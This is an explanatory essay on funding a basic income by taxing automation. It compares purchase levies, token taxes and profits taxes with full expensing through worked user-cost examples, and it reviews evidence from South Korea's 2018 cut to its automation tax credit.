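# Taxing Automation to Fund a Basic Income: Higher Prices, Less Investment, or a Tax on Profits

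## The proposal and the objection to it

A basic income is a regular, equal cash payment to everyone, with no conditions attached. The Basic Income Earth Network, the charity that published Hogg's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), specifies that the money goes to individuals and that nobody has to show that they are poor or looking for work. Because everyone gets it, even a modest basic income is expensive, so its supporters have to say where the money will come from.

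Some supporters of a basic income now propose funding it by taxing automation. Governments get most of their revenue from taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, put the share of US federal tax revenue from labour at about three quarters. If machines and software take over a large part of paid work, that revenue shrinks just as more people need help. An automation tax, meaning any tax that raises the cost of using machines or software in place of workers, looks like a way to recover the lost revenue. A robot tax is an automation tax on robots.

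### Gates, OpenAI and Amodei

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the robot tax famous in February 2017. Morris (2017), in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, quoted his reasoning that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, so the government should tax a robot that does the same work "at a similar level". Gates left the form of the tax open, saying that some of the money could come from the profits from saving labour and some from a direct tax on robots. In the original interview, Quartz's *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*, he said he wanted to slow the spread of automation for a while and to use the money for other kinds of employment, not for a basic income.

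Gates returned to the idea in August 2026 and extended it to AI. A token tax is a charge on the use of AI models, measured in tokens, the small units of text (often a word or part of a word) that models read and write. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged reprint of his essay *The turbulent AI era is here*, Gates complains that the US tax code favours machines over workers, because an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually deduct the price of a robot straight away. He expects a tax on tokens and robots to slow the move away from human labour "a little" and to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. He also wants it to spare uses such as cheaper medicine and education, which would require the tax office to distinguish tokens by use. Within a week, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* on a US bill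 that would place an excise tax (a tax on one particular good or service) on tokens and spend the revenue on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had published a 13-page policy document that April. *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) quotes its tax passage, which lists higher taxes on capital gains at the top, on corporate income and on sustained AI-driven returns, and only then "taxes related to automated labor" as something to explore. The document also proposes a public wealth fund that would give every US citizen a stake in AI growth, and *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (The Next Web, 2026) describes direct dividends to citizens. An equal dividend for every citizen would be a basic income that rises and falls with the fund. OpenAI does not commit itself to any of these ideas,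 and its web page for the document, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls them "intentionally early and exploratory".

Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, makes the link to a basic income most directly. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summer 2026 essay, that a universal basic income could draw on "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, but only after AI has permanently reduced the demand for labour on a large scale. The essay also summarises Anthropic's policy framework, which ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At roughly 5 per cent unemployment Anthropic recommends training grants and wage insurance, and at 10 per cent expanded unemployment insurance. It recommends new tax revenue and perhaps a basic income only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Neither Amodei's sentence on taxes nor OpenAI's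 mentions tokens, which both companies sell.

### Four taxes under one name

These proposals mix four taxes with quite different effects, and the terms "normal return" and "rent" help to distinguish them. Suppose a firm can buy a machine for $100,000 that brings in $112,000 over a year and is then worn out. If investors can earn 5 per cent on equally risky investments abroad, where the tax does not reach, they will fund the machine only if they get back at least $105,000. The $5,000 is the normal return, the lowest return investors will accept. The other $7,000 is rent, which is any income above the normal return. A government could take a good part of the $7,000 and the firm would still buy the machine. Korinek and Lockwood expect rents in an AI economy to come from unimproved land, spectrum rights, datasets that nobody can replicate, and monopoly profits.

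The table compares this machine with a less profitable one, which also costs $100,000 but brings in $106,000. It shows the owners' return on their own money after each tax. They do not buy a machine if that return is below 5 per cent.

| Tax | Machine that brings in $112,000 | Machine that brings in $106,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| 5% levy on the purchase | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 20% tax on all capital income | 9.6% | 4.8% |
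| 20% tax on profits after deducting the investment | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| $5,000 charge on a year's use | 7.0% | 1.0% |

In the narrow sense, a robot tax is a levy on buying or owning machines. It raises the price of a machine whether or not the machine earns anything. A tax on computing hardware works the same way. Cutting a tax break has a similar but weaker effect, as when South Korea reduced its credit for automation equipment in 2018.

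A capital income tax falls on income from capital of every kind, such as profits, interest and dividends, so landlords and bondholders pay it along with the owners of robots. In the table, it stops investment in the less profitable machine because it takes part of the normal return and investors can avoid it by investing abroad. If they couldn't, they would bear more of the tax.

The tax on profits after deducting the investment leaves both returns unchanged because it allows full expensing, which means the firm deducts the whole cost of an investment from taxable profit in the year it makes it. At a 20 per cent rate, deducting a $100,000 investment saves the firm $20,000 in tax, provided it has other profits to set the deduction against, so the owners put up only $80,000. A year later they pay 20 per cent of $112,000, which is $22,400, and keep $89,600, a gain of 12 per cent on their $80,000.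 The government has in effect become a partner with a one-fifth share. Of the $22,400 it receives, $21,000 returns its $20,000 with the normal 5 per cent on top, and the other $1,400 is a fifth of the rent. Korinek and Lockwood describe a looser version, a corporate income tax with deductions for depreciation and interest, and warn that rent is hard to tell from normal return in practice.

A charge on use, such as a token tax, is owed every time the software runs. INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration* defines token taxes as surcharges at the point of sale on model inference, the running of a trained model. When a person pays for a chatbot at home, the charge is an ordinary sales tax. When a company buys tokens to keep its accounts, the charge raises the cost of whatever the company makes, and firms further down the chain pay tax on a price that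 already includes tax. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt sales between businesses. (Korinek sits, unpaid, on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) Their exemption makes sense for raising revenue, but it would spare the uses that replace workers, which Gates wants to make more expensive.

### Who sends the money and who loses it

Economists use "tax incidence" to mean who ends up worse off because of a tax, regardless of who sends the money to the government. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) distinguishes the taxpayer named in the law, the remitter who transfers the money, and the person who finally bears the cost. These can be three different people.

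Suppose a bookkeeping firm does its work with AI and charges each client $100 a month, and a new token tax costs it $10 a month per client. The firm sends the government the full $10, but its owners bear only $2 of it, through lower profit. Clients bear $4 because the firm raises its price to $104. The AI supplier bears $2 by cutting what it charges the firm, workers bear $1 through a smaller pay rise than planned, and the landlord bears $1 through a cheaper lease. Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that appears in the price buyers pay, so here it is 40 per cent.

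The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real pattern, which is that people with good alternatives bear less of the tax. Clients who can easily do their own books will not pay $104. A supplier with plenty of other customers will refuse the discount, but the landowner cannot move the land and so bears more. Economists measure such responses as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one per cent.

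Employers in the United States pay part of the payroll tax. Gates sees this as a reason firms prefer machines, and it is one of the main arguments for a robot tax. *The Case Against Taxing Robots*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, cites research finding that employees bear the employer's share too, through lower wages. If so, abolishing the employer's share would not make labour any cheaper, because wages would rise by the same amount. This argument does not address Gates's other complaint, that a firm can deduct a robot's price at once.

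Workers may also gain from an automation tax if it stops a machine from taking their job. Bruegel's *Taxing robots?* (2017), a round-up of reactions to the first Gates interview, summarises the economist Tyler Cowen's view. If firms' demand for robots is very elastic, a tax shifts them strongly back towards labour, and workers might gain more from it than from a wage subsidy, part of which employers keep. But Cowen also notes that firms might use natural resources instead, or pay the energy cost of making the product abroad and shipping it home.

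### Dearer machines, fewer machines, higher prices

The objection is that a tax makes machines more expensive, so some firms keep their old methods and output per worker grows more slowly. Other firms buy the machines anyway and raise their prices to cover the tax. They cannot absorb it, because competition has already reduced their profits to the normal return, and investors who get less than that will move their money elsewhere. On this view, the owners of automation, whom the tax was meant to reach, are no worse off, and consumers fund their own basic income through higher prices.

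ITIF argues the investment half of the objection at length. Less investment lowers productivity, which leaves a smaller economy and less federal revenue, so the tax reduces the budget it was supposed to fund. On prices, ITIF argues that firms that install robots usually cut their costs and pass a significant share of the savings on to customers. A tax that stops the purchase therefore also prevents the price cut, and customers lose even though nobody has paid the tax.

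ITIF also says that this depends on competition. Owners could keep most of the gains from automation only where competition is weak, and ITIF saw no convincing case that the new technology would bring monopoly to nearly every industry. It made that judgement before the end of 2022 and was mostly considering industrial robots. Korinek and Lockwood, writing about AI in 2026, list monopoly profits from market concentration as a possible source of rent. Where owners earn rent, they have something to lose, which weakens the second half of the objection.

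Most of the critics Bruegel collected oppose taxing machines but have little against taxing their owners. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called Gates's idea "protectionism against progress" and saw no reason to single out robots among labour-saving inventions. He added that innovators capture only a small part of the benefit they create, so one could as well subsidise them. If he is right, there is also less rent to tax. He would let the robots work and use suitable taxes and transfers to look after displaced workers. The economist Noah Smith thought firms were adopting technology too slowly, and doubted that anyone could tell a machine that replaces people from one that helps them. He also wanted to spread capital income more widely. Izabella Kaminska of the *Financial Times* regarded the robot tax as a higher corporation tax or wealth tax under another name, open to all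 the usual arguments against those taxes.

Gates concedes that the tax would reduce efficiency but says the loss is worth it. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, quotes him as saying that critics ignore the wider value of work and that a fast-growing economy can tolerate "a little inefficiency". This does not resolve a conflict within his plan. A machine that a firm decides not to buy brings in no tax, so the better the tax protects jobs, the less it raises for retraining or a basic income.

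### A dividend instead of a tax

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, assumed in 2017 that Gates's tax would finance something like a basic income, and he liked that purpose better than the tax. In the World Economic Forum's *Taxing robots won't work, says Yanis Varoufakis*, he imagines a farmer, Luke, who replaces his harvester driver, Ken, with a robot. To charge income tax on the robot, the tax office would have to start from Ken's last salary and then argue with Luke every year over how it would have changed. Robots that do jobs no human ever did would have no previous salary to start from. He also sees no reason to tax the robot but not the harvester, which displaced far more workers. A one-off tax at purchase would fail too, he argues, because manufacturers would build the robot into the harvester until nobody could price the two separately.

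Varoufakis proposes a universal basic dividend instead. Whenever a company first sells shares to the public, a fixed portion would go into a public trust, which would pay out its income equally to everyone. If the company gets nothing for those shares, its founders lose that portion of all future dividends, much as they would under a tax, so Varoufakis's description of the scheme as "no new tax" is too generous. But when the company later invests its own earnings, the trust shares the cost as well as the return, because it gives up dividends while the money goes into machines. For these investments, the dividend works much like the profits tax with full expensing and gives the firm no reason to pass up a worthwhile machine.

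Companies that never sell shares to the public would escape the tax, and Luke's farm is presumably one of them. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies, without waiting for a share sale, to start a public wealth fund. A one-time tax could not discourage investments already made, but it could discourage new ones if investors expected a second tax.

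## How a tax changes the choice between a worker and a machine

A purchase levy, a profits tax and a token charge all act through a firm's decision whether to keep paying someone to do a particular job or install a machine. The firm compares the yearly cost of the two. A worker's cost includes wages, the employer's payroll tax and any benefits. A firm pays for a machine once but uses it for years, so economists convert the price into a yearly user cost, which is the return the machine's owner requires, plus wear and taxes, minus tax deductions. A leasing company that just broke even would charge a rent equal to the user cost.

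### The adoption rule

A warehouse owner could replace one packer with a robot priced at $100,000. The owner could earn 5 per cent on that money elsewhere, so the robot has to return $5,000 a year. It also loses a tenth of its value to wear each year, which costs another $10,000. The user cost before tax is therefore (r + d)p, or $15,000, where r is the required return, d is the rate of wear and p is the price. Running costs, m, such as electricity, software subscriptions and supervision, add $20,000, bringing the total to $35,000 a year. The packer's cost, w, is $50,000 a year, so the firm automates and saves $15,000.

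This comparison assumes the robot does one packer's work to the same standard. If it does the work of two packers, w is $100,000. If it breaks things, m includes the cost of the breakage.

Now add a tax at rate t on the purchase. The owner needs a return on the tax as well as on the price, and pays the tax again when replacing what has worn out, so the whole user cost rises in proportion. The firm automates the job if

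(r + d)p(1 + t) + m < w

At the break-even tax the two sides are equal and the firm has no reason to prefer either. Subtracting m and (r + d)p from both sides then leaves (r + d)p × t on the left and w − m − (r + d)p on the right. The right-hand side is the cost saving, meaning the worker's cost for a task minus the machine's full cost for the same task. So

break-even tax = cost saving ÷ (r + d)p

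For the packing robot this is $15,000 divided by $15,000, or 100 per cent. The government could double the robot's price with a tax before the warehouse would go back to employing the packer.

Suppose the warehouse could also buy a sorting robot for the same price as the packing robot. The sorting robot needs much more supervision, so its running costs are $34,000 and its full cost is $49,000. It saves $1,000 compared with a sorter who costs $50,000, so its break-even tax is $1,000 divided by $15,000, or 6.7 per cent. A 10 per cent tax would stop the firm from buying the sorting robot but would not affect its decision about the packing robot. The tax therefore changes the firm's choice when the machine would have added little profit.

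The profit that matters here is the saving on the particular job, not the company's overall profit. A very rich retailer will give up the sorting robot at a 10 per cent tax because the human sorter is now cheaper, while a struggling competitor will keep buying packing robots if it can still raise money at 5 per cent.

The saving from replacing a worker with a machine can also shrink as more firms automate. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a model of the European Union's economy and public budgets, assumes that the saving is initially 20 per cent of the worker's cost. If firms can rent as much capital as they like at the world price, it stays at 20 per cent. If the stock of capital is fixed, a wave of automation raises the rent on capital by about 9 per cent, and the saving falls to 3 or 4 per cent. The higher rent accounts for only about half of that fall, so by the model's formula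 the rest must come from lower wages. Capital is the machine's only cost in the model, so the break-even tax is 25 per cent when the saving is 20 per cent and about 4 per cent when the saving is 4 per cent. A modest tax could therefore stop a lot of automation when capital is scarce, but very little when it is plentiful.

The adoption rule also shows why a higher rate can raise less money. Suppose a chain of warehouses has room for 100 packing robots and 900 sorting robots. At a 5 per cent tax, the chain installs them all, and the tax raises $5 million. At 10 per cent, it installs only the packing robots, and the tax raises $1 million. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models the same effect with a tax on the amount of automation, which directly alters each firm's condition for automating one more task. The tax can greatly change firms'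 behaviour while collecting little, and a rate high enough to deter all automation collects nothing.

### Taxing the purchase or taxing the use

The break-even formula divides by the user cost, so a purchase tax has the most effect on machines that are expensive to buy and cheap to run. AI software is often cheap to set up and expensive to run. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, might answer customers' letters in place of an office worker who costs $50,000 a year. Setting it up costs $10,000, which makes the user cost $1,500 at the same return and wear. Running it costs $47,500 a year, mostly for tokens. It saves $1,000, the same as the sorting robot. The table shows how high the tax on each machine can go before the firm prefers the worker.

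| Machine | User cost | Running cost | Cost saving | Break-even tax on purchase | Break-even tax on running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing robot | $15,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | 100% | 75% |
| Sorting robot | $15,000 | $34,000 | $1,000 | 6.7% | 2.9% |
| AI agent | $1,500 | $47,500 | $1,000 | 67% | 2.1% |

A robot tax of 10 per cent would stop the firm from choosing the sorting robot over a worker, but it would not stop the firm from choosing the AI agent, even if the law counted the agent as a robot. A token tax of 3 per cent would do so if tokens made up most of the agent's running cost. If tokens made up only half, the break-even rate would be about 4 per cent. These figures assume that the AI supplier passes the whole tax on to the firm. If the supplier absorbed part of it, the rate would have to be higher to change the firm's choice.

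A firm can also avoid a narrow tax by buying a machine that the tax does not cover. Brookings' *Tax not the robots* describes the US Census Bureau's attempt to define a robot for a survey of manufacturers. The definition covered machines for tasks such as welding, packing and handling materials, but the Bureau told firms to leave out driverless forklifts. If a tax followed the same rules, a factory would pay it on a robotic arm, but a warehouse could replace its forklift drivers without paying it.

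### A tax on profits

A profits tax differs from both because the firm subtracts its costs before it pays. The firm deducts wages and running costs in the year it pays them. At a tax rate T of 25 per cent, a $50,000 worker reduces the firm's tax by $12,500 and so costs it $37,500 after tax. The tax reduces running costs and income by the same quarter, so it does not change how wages compare with running costs.

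The price of the machine is the exception, because tax codes often make a firm spread that deduction over several years. A deduction next year is worth less than one today, since the firm could have earned a return on the tax saving in the meantime. Let z be the present value of the deductions for each dollar invested, meaning what they are all worth on the day of purchase. The machine then costs the firm p(1 − Tz) after the tax saving. What the machine earns in a year also shrinks, by the factor (1 − T). For the owner to break even, the after-tax earnings must cover the return and wear on the after-tax price:

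user cost × (1 − T) = (r + d)p(1 − Tz)

Dividing by (1 − T) gives the formula that Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson published in 1967 and that economists still use:

user cost = (r + d)p(1 − Tz) ÷ (1 − T)

With T at 25 per cent and z at 0.8, the fraction is 0.80 divided by 0.75, or 1.067. The tax therefore raises the user cost by 6.7 per cent, from $15,000 to $16,000. With $34,000 of running costs, the sorting robot now costs $50,000 in total, the same as the sorter. This profits tax removes the robot's cost advantage, as a 6.7 per cent purchase tax would. The packing robot now costs $36,000, which is still much cheaper than the packer.

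If the firm can deduct the whole price at once, z is 1 and the fraction becomes (1 − T) ÷ (1 − T), which equals 1 whether the tax rate is 25 per cent or 60. Both robots are therefore as attractive as they were without the tax. The partnership between government and firm described earlier is one example of this result.

In practice, z depends on the tax code's deduction schedule. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) gives the ordinary US schedule for a machine that the code treats as lasting ten years. The firm deducts 10 per cent of the price in the first year, 18 per cent in the second, 14.4 per cent in the third and smaller amounts through the eleventh. At a 5 per cent return, those deductions are worth about 84 cents per dollar invested. At the current US corporate rate of 21 per cent, the schedule raises the user cost by 4.3 per cent.

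Tax credits fit into the same formula. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026), a study of US energy subsidies, includes an investment tax credit in it, which lets the firm subtract a fraction k of the machine's price directly from its tax bill. If the firm can deduct the price at once but must reduce that deduction by the amount of the credit, the user cost is (r + d)p(1 − k). A 3 per cent credit is therefore equivalent to a 3 per cent subsidy on the purchase, and withdrawing it raises the cost of machines as much as introducing a 3 per cent robot tax.

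*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper on firms that automate more than is good for them collectively, argues against a profits tax because it would not reduce automation. A firm that keeps a share (1 − t) of its profit will still choose whatever earns the most before tax, whereas a levy on each automated task can reduce automation. Paying out the proceeds as a basic income does not reduce automation in this model either, because the extra spending adds the same amount to a firm's profit however much it automates. The paper calls the profits tax a capital income tax, but unlike most such taxes it falls only on what remains after every cost, which is the case where z is 1. A government that wants money for a basic income, rather than fewer machines, would see the tax's lack of effect on automation as an advantage.

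*The Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms* (2021) proves that a corporate tax with full expensing, which does not discourage investment, still collects revenue once the economy has settled into steady growth. Before then, it collects money only in periods when investment is smaller than capital's share of output, and it loses money when investment is larger. When a firm buys a $100,000 robot that earns only the normal return, a government with a 25 per cent tax rate gives up $25,000 in the year of purchase. After that, the robot earns $15,000 a year, the firm deducts $10,000 for replacing what wears out, and the government collects $1,250 on the remaining $5,000. That is only the normal 5 per cent return on the government's $25,000, so its real gain again comes only from machines that earn rent. A government that relied on this tax for a basic income might also receive very little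 during an investment boom and much more afterwards.

### When a profits tax is not neutral

The tax cancels out of the machine's cost only if the owners use their own money. If the firm borrows, it can deduct the interest as well as the price, so it gets relief twice for the same cost. Acemoglu and his co-authors give the formula for this case, which with full expensing reduces to (r(1 − T) + d)p. At a 25 per cent tax rate, a $100,000 robot then has a user cost of $13,750 instead of $15,000. If the robot also has running costs of $36,000, its full cost without any tax is $51,000, and no firm would use it to replace a $50,000 worker. With borrowed money and the two deductions it costs $49,750, and the firm buys it. The tax system has subsidised a machine that costs more than the worker before tax, and a higher tax rate makes the subsidy bigger. The lender may owe tax on the interest, which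 would recover some of the subsidy, but in the United States a large part of interest goes to pension accounts and other untaxed holders.

Losses, by contrast, can raise the cost of using a robot. A firm with plenty of other profit uses the whole deduction at once. A new firm whose only asset is one robot has too little profit to do so, and most governments do not refund the tax value of the unused part. US law lets the firm carry the loss forward to later years. If the robot earns $15,000 in its first year and a tenth less each year as it wears out, the firm needs almost eleven years to use up a $100,000 deduction. At a 5 per cent return, the deduction is then worth about 80 cents on the dollar. With a 25 per cent tax rate, the new firm therefore faces the 6.7 per cent increase in user cost, while an established competitor with the same robot faces none.

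Full expensing keeps a profits tax from discouraging investment, but firms can still move a whole project to a country with a lower rate. If a firm could earn the packing robot's $15,000 saving equally well abroad, it would owe $3,750 under a 25 per cent profits tax at home and $2,250 under a 15 per cent tax abroad. The robot is worth buying in either country. But if moving costs less than $1,500 a year, the firm has reason to go, and the home country would lose the revenue and perhaps the other jobs on the site.

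The neutrality also depends on a stable tax rate. Suppose a firm deducts a robot's price at 21 per cent and the government then raises the rate to 28 per cent before the robot generates any income. The robot's user cost rises by almost 10 per cent (0.79/0.72). A firm that expects the increase will put off buying machines until it can deduct them at 28 per cent. If the increase is unexpected, the firm has already bought the robot and just pays more tax.

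Finally, shareholders may owe tax on dividends and on the sale of their shares. This tax is not part of T, but it can raise r. If investors require a 5 per cent return after a 20 per cent dividend tax, they need 6.25 per cent before the tax, which raises the robot's user cost from $15,000 to $16,250. If they accept the lower return instead, the tax does not affect the firm's choice.

### Full expensing in US law

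The United States currently allows full expensing for most of the things firms automate with. The 2017 tax law introduced it for equipment and software, then phased it down from 2023. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 restored it permanently. The House Ways and Means Committee's *The Working Families Tax Cuts Fuels America's Economic Growth* (2026) notes that without the 2025 law, firms could have deducted only 20 per cent of the price immediately in 2026. *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (Brosy, 2025) adds that research spending qualifies permanently, and that factory buildings qualify if construction begins by the end of 2029 and they are in use before 2031.

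The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) calculates how this affects break-even investments. A marginal effective tax rate is the share of a break-even investment's return that goes to taxes over the investment's life, including the taxes that shareholders and lenders pay. A negative rate is a subsidy. The table gives the rates for corporations. The mixed rates assume that a firm borrows about a third of the money it invests.

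| Investment | Before the 2025 law, mixed finance | After it, mixed finance | After it, shareholders' money only | After it, borrowed money only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% | 9.3% | −21.2% |
| Prepackaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
| Factory buildings | 23.5% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% | 26.8% | 2.8% |

Brosy's separate model at the Tax Policy Center shows a similar drop for equipment, 8.4 percentage points. Under the user cost formula, raising the immediate deduction from 40 to 100 per cent should lower the user cost of a machine on the ten-year schedule by about 2.5 per cent, in line with the 2.5 per cent fall the Congressional Research Service reports for corporate equipment.

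Under these rules, a higher corporate tax rate would not discourage firms from buying robots with shareholders' money. If Congress raised the rate from 21 to 28 per cent, the yearly tax on the packing robot's $15,000 saving would rise from $3,150 to $4,200, and the warehouse would still want the robot. The objection that the tax will stop firms from buying machines is weak for these purchases, except for projects that can move abroad. The higher rate would increase the subsidy for robots bought with borrowed money, because the law's limit on deducting interest affects few firms. The Congressional Research Service assumes that corporations can still deduct 98 per cent of their interest. Congress could remove this subsidy by ending the interest deduction for investments that firms expense.

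By contrast, firms deduct the cost of office buildings and shops over 39 years. At a 5 per cent return, those deductions are worth about 44 cents per dollar spent. The 21 per cent tax therefore raises the user cost of an office building by 15 per cent, and a 28 per cent tax would raise it by 22 per cent. A higher corporate rate would discourage new offices more than new robots.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed ending expensing for equipment and adding excise taxes on automating technology, according to the Tax Foundation, a US think tank that opposes the idea. Returning to the ten-year schedule would work like a purchase tax of 4.3 per cent at today's corporate rate, or 6.3 per cent at a 28 per cent rate. Even then, the sorting robot would still save about $50 a year. Ending expensing would therefore do little to protect jobs, and it would discourage investment in all equipment, including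 machines that replace nobody.

### So-so automation

The sorting robot is an example of so-so automation, Acemoglu and Restrepo's term for automation that replaces workers while lowering costs only slightly. Economists usually expect automation to hurt workers by taking over their tasks and to help them by making production cheaper, which lets firms sell more and hire for other tasks. A machine that cuts the cost of a $50,000 job by $1,000 takes over the worker's tasks but lowers costs too little to lead to much hiring.

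Acemoglu and colleagues show that every economy has some automation that saves almost nothing. Firms first automate the tasks where machines have the greatest advantage, then the next best, and stop when a machine costs as much as a worker. Automating the last of these tasks therefore saves almost nothing. A small automation tax does little damage to output because these are the first tasks it returns to workers. If labour taxes have already pushed employment too low, the jobs the tax preserves are worth more than the lost output, so the economists recommend an additional tax on machines that do such tasks.

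In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, the Tax Foundation's reply, Watson questions whether so-so automation is easy to recognise. He takes the self-checkout till as the standard example and points out that it frees shop assistants for other useful work. He adds that cash machines reduced the number of tellers in each bank branch, but banks opened enough new branches to make up for the lost jobs. Both examples describe effects that follow the machine's arrival, which the firm's own cost saving does not measure.

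Lawrence Katz, a labour economist who commented on the paper when Brookings published it, makes the same point with driverless lorries. A haulage company might save very little by replacing its drivers. But if enough companies did so, long-distance transport could become so cheap that new markets opened up and local delivery work increased. He adds that a small cost saving may be enough to keep a factory open against foreign competition, so that a so-so machine protects the jobs that remain. A tax office that looked only at each firm's saving would tax both the driverless lorries and the factory's machine.

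The second commentator, Eric Zwick, doubts that the tax office could target such machines. When US law began to allow faster deductions for short-lived assets, consultants built a business on helping companies reclassify parts of their new buildings as short-lived. He expects an automation tax to create plenty of similar work for accountants.

### The US tax gap between labour and capital

The best-known estimates for testing Gates's complaint that the tax code favours machines are from Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's paper. They measure the effective tax on labour as the share of an employer's spending on a worker that does not reach the worker. Payroll tax takes 15.3 per cent of the salary and income tax about 10 per cent. They also count part of the cost of benefits such as health insurance, because workers value a dollar of benefits at only about 65 cents. The total is 25.5 per cent of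 the employer's spending, or 33.5 per cent including the welfare payments that people lose when they take a job.

The effective tax rate on equipment and software measures the gap between what an investment earns and what finally reaches the investors. It was about 20 per cent in 2000 and 10 per cent in the 2010s, and fell to 5 per cent after the 2017 tax law. More generous deductions explain about half of the fall up to the 2010s. Share ownership is another large reason the rate is low. US households directly held only 37 per cent of corporate equity in 2018, and the estimate treats the rest, which belongs to funds and tax-free accounts, as exempt from any further tax.

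Critics say the figure for capital is too low. The Cato Institute's Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, attributes this largely to timing, since expensing postpones tax without cancelling it. Zwick raised a more careful version of this worry in 2020. The disputed estimates use the tax that corporations actually paid, which falls when they take deductions early and rises again later. The Congressional Research Service avoids this problem by starting from the 21 per cent rate in the law and discounting every future payment. It still finds rates of 3.3 per cent for corporate equipment and 1.8 per cent for prepackaged software, so the low rate on break-even machines is not a measurement error. Borrowing explains much of it, since the rates are 9.3 and 7.8 per cent for investments that shareholders fund. Nobody in this debate has produced an equally thorough update of the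 labour figure.

Other estimates of the two burdens are much closer together. Watson cites work by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, two economists who generally favour higher taxes on the rich, in which labour taxes were only slightly higher than capital taxes in 2018. Michel puts the top combined federal rate on corporate profits, counting both the company's tax and the shareholder's, at roughly 40 per cent. These figures include the tax on rent, which the 3.3 per cent figure leaves out. The rate on a break-even machine is the relevant one for the firm's choice between the sorter and the sorting robot, but the average rate better shows how much the owners of a very profitable AI company already pay.

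The gap also does not translate directly into a bias in the adoption rule. Watson and Michel both point out that firms have always been able to deduct wages immediately, so full expensing treats the machine the same way under the corporate tax. The remaining difference is mainly the payroll and income taxes on workers, which encourage automation only if they raise w, the employer's cost. If workers bear these taxes through lower pay, as ITIF argued about the employer's payroll tax, the sorter still costs the firm $50,000 and its choice does not change. An employer cannot cut the pay of someone who already earns the minimum wage to offset the payroll tax, so the bias is probably strongest for the lowest-paid jobs.

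Acemoglu still favours narrowing the gap between taxes on workers and taxes on machines. The Hamilton Project, a policy programme at Brookings, recommends bringing the marginal taxes on hiring and training workers closer to those on equipment and software. Congress could do this by taxing machines more or taxing work less, but only taxing machines more would raise money for a basic income.

The gap affects public revenue even where it does not change what firms buy. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) summarises a Yale Budget Lab projection in which rapid AI growth adds as much as $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, but in the projection some income moves from wages to profits, which the government taxes at lower rates.

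## What happened to investment when taxes on automation changed

Economists can use the user cost formula to predict whether a tax will raise or lower investment. The size of the effect depends on how many machines are close to break-even, which they can only learn by studying real tax changes. The closest thing to a robot tax so far is South Korea's decision to cut a tax credit for automation equipment from 2018. Economists have also studied reforms in Japan, Finland and the United States that made machines cheaper.

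### South Korea's credit

South Korea introduced the credit in 2002, on top of the usual deductions for depreciation. The eligible equipment included robots, computer-controlled machine tools, automatic warehouses, chip-making equipment and software for managing orders. From January 2018, the government cut the credit by two percentage points for all firms except small ones.

| Firm | Credit until 2017 | Credit from 2018 |
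|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% |
| Medium | 5% | 3% |
| Large | 3% | 1% |

In a short summary, ITIF describes the reform as a cut from 7 to 3 per cent for large firms, which is twice the actual change.

Newspapers treated the cut as a robot tax from the start. *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon, 2017) reported that the plan might slow automation, and by 10 August that year the trade site Robotics and Automation News (2017) was calling Korea the first country to introduce such a tax. The Korean free-market think tank CFE (2022) rejects the label, because the government was trimming tax breaks in general and did not have robots in mind. That motive makes no difference to a firm buying a robot, though it makes the cut's effect easier to estimate. A government that was not reacting to robot purchases is less likely to have cut the credit just when those purchases were about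 to fall anyway. But the same government changed several other taxes in 2018, and their effects are hard to separate from the effect of the credit cut.

Holtmann, Braun and three colleagues (2025), in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, estimated how the cut affected robot purchases, corporate investment and employment. The results below come from their revised version, a chapter of Braun's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026).

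The economists had no record of which firm bought which robot, so they looked for the effect in two sources. The International Federation of Robotics counts new robots by country and industry, and company accounts group each firm's robots with its other fixed assets.

The industry data cover Korean industries and the same industries in Japan from 2014 to 2021. Robot installations in the two countries moved in parallel before the reform. Afterwards, Korean industries installed 28 per cent fewer robots a year than their Japanese counterparts, according to the chapter's introduction, or 30.2 per cent fewer, according to its results section. Measured in numbers of robots, the estimated fall is 547 per industry per year, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

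Within Korea, installations fell most in industries where many firms had lost part of the credit. Installations ended up 76 per cent lower in the two-fifths of industries with the most firms affected than in the two-fifths with the fewest.

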